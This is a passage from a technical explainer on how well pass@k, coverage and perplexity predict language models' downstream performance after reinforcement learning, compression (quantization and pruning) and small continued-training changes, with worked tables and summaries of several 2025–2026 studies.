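"Same data" means the models learned from samples of one collection of solutions, with different numbers of examples and passes over them. When Kang and colleagues varied the kind of solutions instead, they couldn't use loss, because each model would have had an advantage on text like its own training examples. Pass@64 avoids this problem but requires at least 64 responses per problem and a way to check them. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) likewise reports that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards.

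### Coverage

Why would the chance of one success in 64 attempts be such a good predictor? Reinforcement learning works by making successful responses more likely, so it needs some successes to start with. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, develop a theory around this idea. Coverage is, informally, the probability a base model gives to good responses. Their formal measure counts the good responses that the model makes far too rare:

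Cov_N = probability that π(y | x) ÷ π̂(y | x) ≥ N

Here x is a prompt, y is a response drawn from the distribution π, and π̂ is the model. In most of the theory, π is the distribution of the pretraining data, which the paper assumes includes good responses. N is roughly the number of attempts one can make. If Cov_100 is 20%, the model gives a fifth of the responses at most a hundredth of the probability they have under π. Lower values are therefore better, despite the name.

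Cross-entropy averages the logarithm of the model's probability, whereas Cov_N depends only on how often that probability is too low by a factor of N. The two can disagree. Suppose each prompt has one correct response, to which π gives a probability of 1, and software can recognize it:

| | Model S | Model T |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct response | 0.9 on 80% of prompts, 0.001 on the rest | 0.1 on every prompt |
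| Cross-entropy per response | 1.47 | 2.30 |
| Cov_100 | 20% | 0% |
| Success with one response | 72% | 10% |
| Success with the best of 10 | 80% | 65% |
| Success with the best of 100 | 82% | Over 99.9% |

Model S has much lower cross-entropy and is the better choice for a single answer, but Model T is better if one can sample 100 responses, because it has better coverage. Coverage would also matter in reinforcement learning. With 16 responses per prompt, S would produce no correct response 98% of the time on its hard prompts, so there would be almost nothing to reward.

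Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N selection to succeed when a reward identifies correct responses. For reinforcement learning, they write that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary, but that the minimum conditions are unknown.

They also prove a link between cross-entropy and coverage. For N greater than e,

Cov_N ≤ KL ÷ (ln N − 1)

where KL is the part of the cross-entropy per response that a perfect model could remove. The guarantee is weak for long responses, because KL adds up over tokens. An excess loss of 0.05 nats per token gives a KL of 50 nats over 1,000 tokens. To guarantee a Cov_N of at most 10%, N would have to be e⁵⁰¹.

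The main theorem is that coverage can improve much faster than this as the amount of training data grows. A coin that lands heads once in 1,000 tosses shows why. A model trained on 500 tosses will probably have no heads in its training data, so it will give heads a probability of zero. Its KL is then infinite, but it leaves just 0.1% of outcomes uncovered.

For a simplified language model with d parameters, n training examples and responses of H tokens, the results are roughly:

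- KL can be at least H ÷ 4n, even when the model has only one parameter, so it grows in proportion to the length of the response.
- Cov_N is at most about d ÷ n, multiplied by factors that grow only with the logarithms of H and n.

Part of the general bound on Cov_N also shrinks in proportion to 1/ln N, so the guarantee improves with more attempts. The theorem assumes that training finds the model with the highest likelihood on the training data, and that the true distribution is among the models it could find. Ordinary gradient descent can do worse on long responses, but the paper proves that limiting the size of each update helps.

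A model with lower cross-entropy does not necessarily have better coverage. In an experiment with paths through graphs, KL divergence kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse. When N was large, coverage predicted best-of-N success better than KL divergence did.

One can't compute Cov_N directly because the true distribution is unknown, so Chen and colleagues propose a tournament. It compares each model with every rival by counting the held-out responses to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability. The winner is the model whose highest count against any rival is lowest. With N set to 10, T gives the correct response at least ten times as much probability as S on 20% of prompts. On the others, S gives it only nine times as much as T, which is below the threshold. T therefore wins, although the same likelihoods made S look better on average. In the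 graph experiment, this method chose better checkpoints than KL did.

Coverage concerns complete responses, so a model can have every skill a task needs and still lack coverage. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained three small language models on artificial tasks that combine simple operations. Some checkpoints could perform each operation reliably but didn't improve with reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution. A modest number of examples showing how to combine the operations was enough for reinforcement learning to work. Qu also warns that pass@k is misleading when answers are easy to guess.

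### Perplexity as a check on compressed models

Two common ways to compress a model are quantization, which stores the parameters with fewer bits, and pruning, which sets many of them to zero. Developers often check the compressed model by measuring its perplexity on Wikipedia text, which requires no labels. Compression should be a favorable case for perplexity, since all the versions come from the same model and share a tokenizer.

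Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Predicts Recovery*, compressed Llama-3.1-8B in six ways and tested each version on financial tasks. The classification tasks include judging the sentiment of a sentence, and the numerical questions mostly require calculations from financial reports. The last two columns show how many percentage points each version lost on average compared with the original model, which had a perplexity of 7.22.

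| Method | Type | WikiText perplexity | Loss on classification | Loss on numerical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothQuant | Quantization | 7.33 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| GPTQ | Quantization | 7.49 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| AWQ | Quantization | 7.62 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| RTN | Quantization | 7.96 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| SparseGPT | Pruning | 9.57 | 13.6 | 18.3 |
| Wanda | Pruning | 18.17 | 18.9 | 40.8 |

Perplexity ranks the six methods in the same order as their performance on classification. On numerical questions, GPTQ is second by perplexity but fourth by performance. The other five are in the right order, so perplexity orders 13 of the 15 pairs correctly. The difference between GPTQ and RTN is too small to mean much, but choosing GPTQ over AWQ for its lower perplexity would have lost almost 4 points.

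GPTQ's perplexity may be misleadingly low, because GPTQ uses sample text to decide how to adjust the parameters, and in this test both the sample and the evaluation text came from WikiText. RTN uses no sample text.

Perplexity also didn't show how much more pruning hurt some tasks than others. With Wanda, the average score on numerical questions dropped from 62.7% to 21.9%, a far bigger loss than on classification. The most damaged pruned model reached the limit of 2,048 tokens on about 45% of questions, often because it repeated itself or went off track. Perplexity can't measure this directly because it is computed on a fixed text, without the model writing anything. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which pruning badly damaged performance on knowledge-intensive tasks while leaving perplexity almost unchanged. They recommend running the original and compressed models on the same task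 examples and reporting results for numerical questions separately.

### Small changes to one model

Perplexity predicts task performance even less well when the versions of a model differ only slightly. Iyer and Shani (2026), in *Every Part Has Its Role*, continued training Llama-3-8B to predict the next token on text with some words replaced by related ones. For example, "The tired coach ran home" might become "The tired trainer ran home". They call this post-training, but it involves no reinforcement learning or instruction tuning. For each model, they trained a matching control on repeated copies of the original sentences.

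When a language model chose the replacements to fit the sentence, the improvement in perplexity over the control had a Pearson correlation of 0.38 with the improvement in average accuracy on seven classification tasks, after fine-tuning on each task. The correlation was 0.30 and not statistically significant when the replacements came from a dictionary, which could supply a synonym for the wrong sense of a word, such as "bus" for "coach" when the coach is a person.

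If both improvements are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.38 means that about 62% of pairs are in the right order. Some of the scatter probably comes from differences between the tasks. Accuracy on GLUE rose by as much as 31 points in some conditions, enough to raise a seven-task average by more than 4 points. The results for spam, hate speech and emotion hardly changed.
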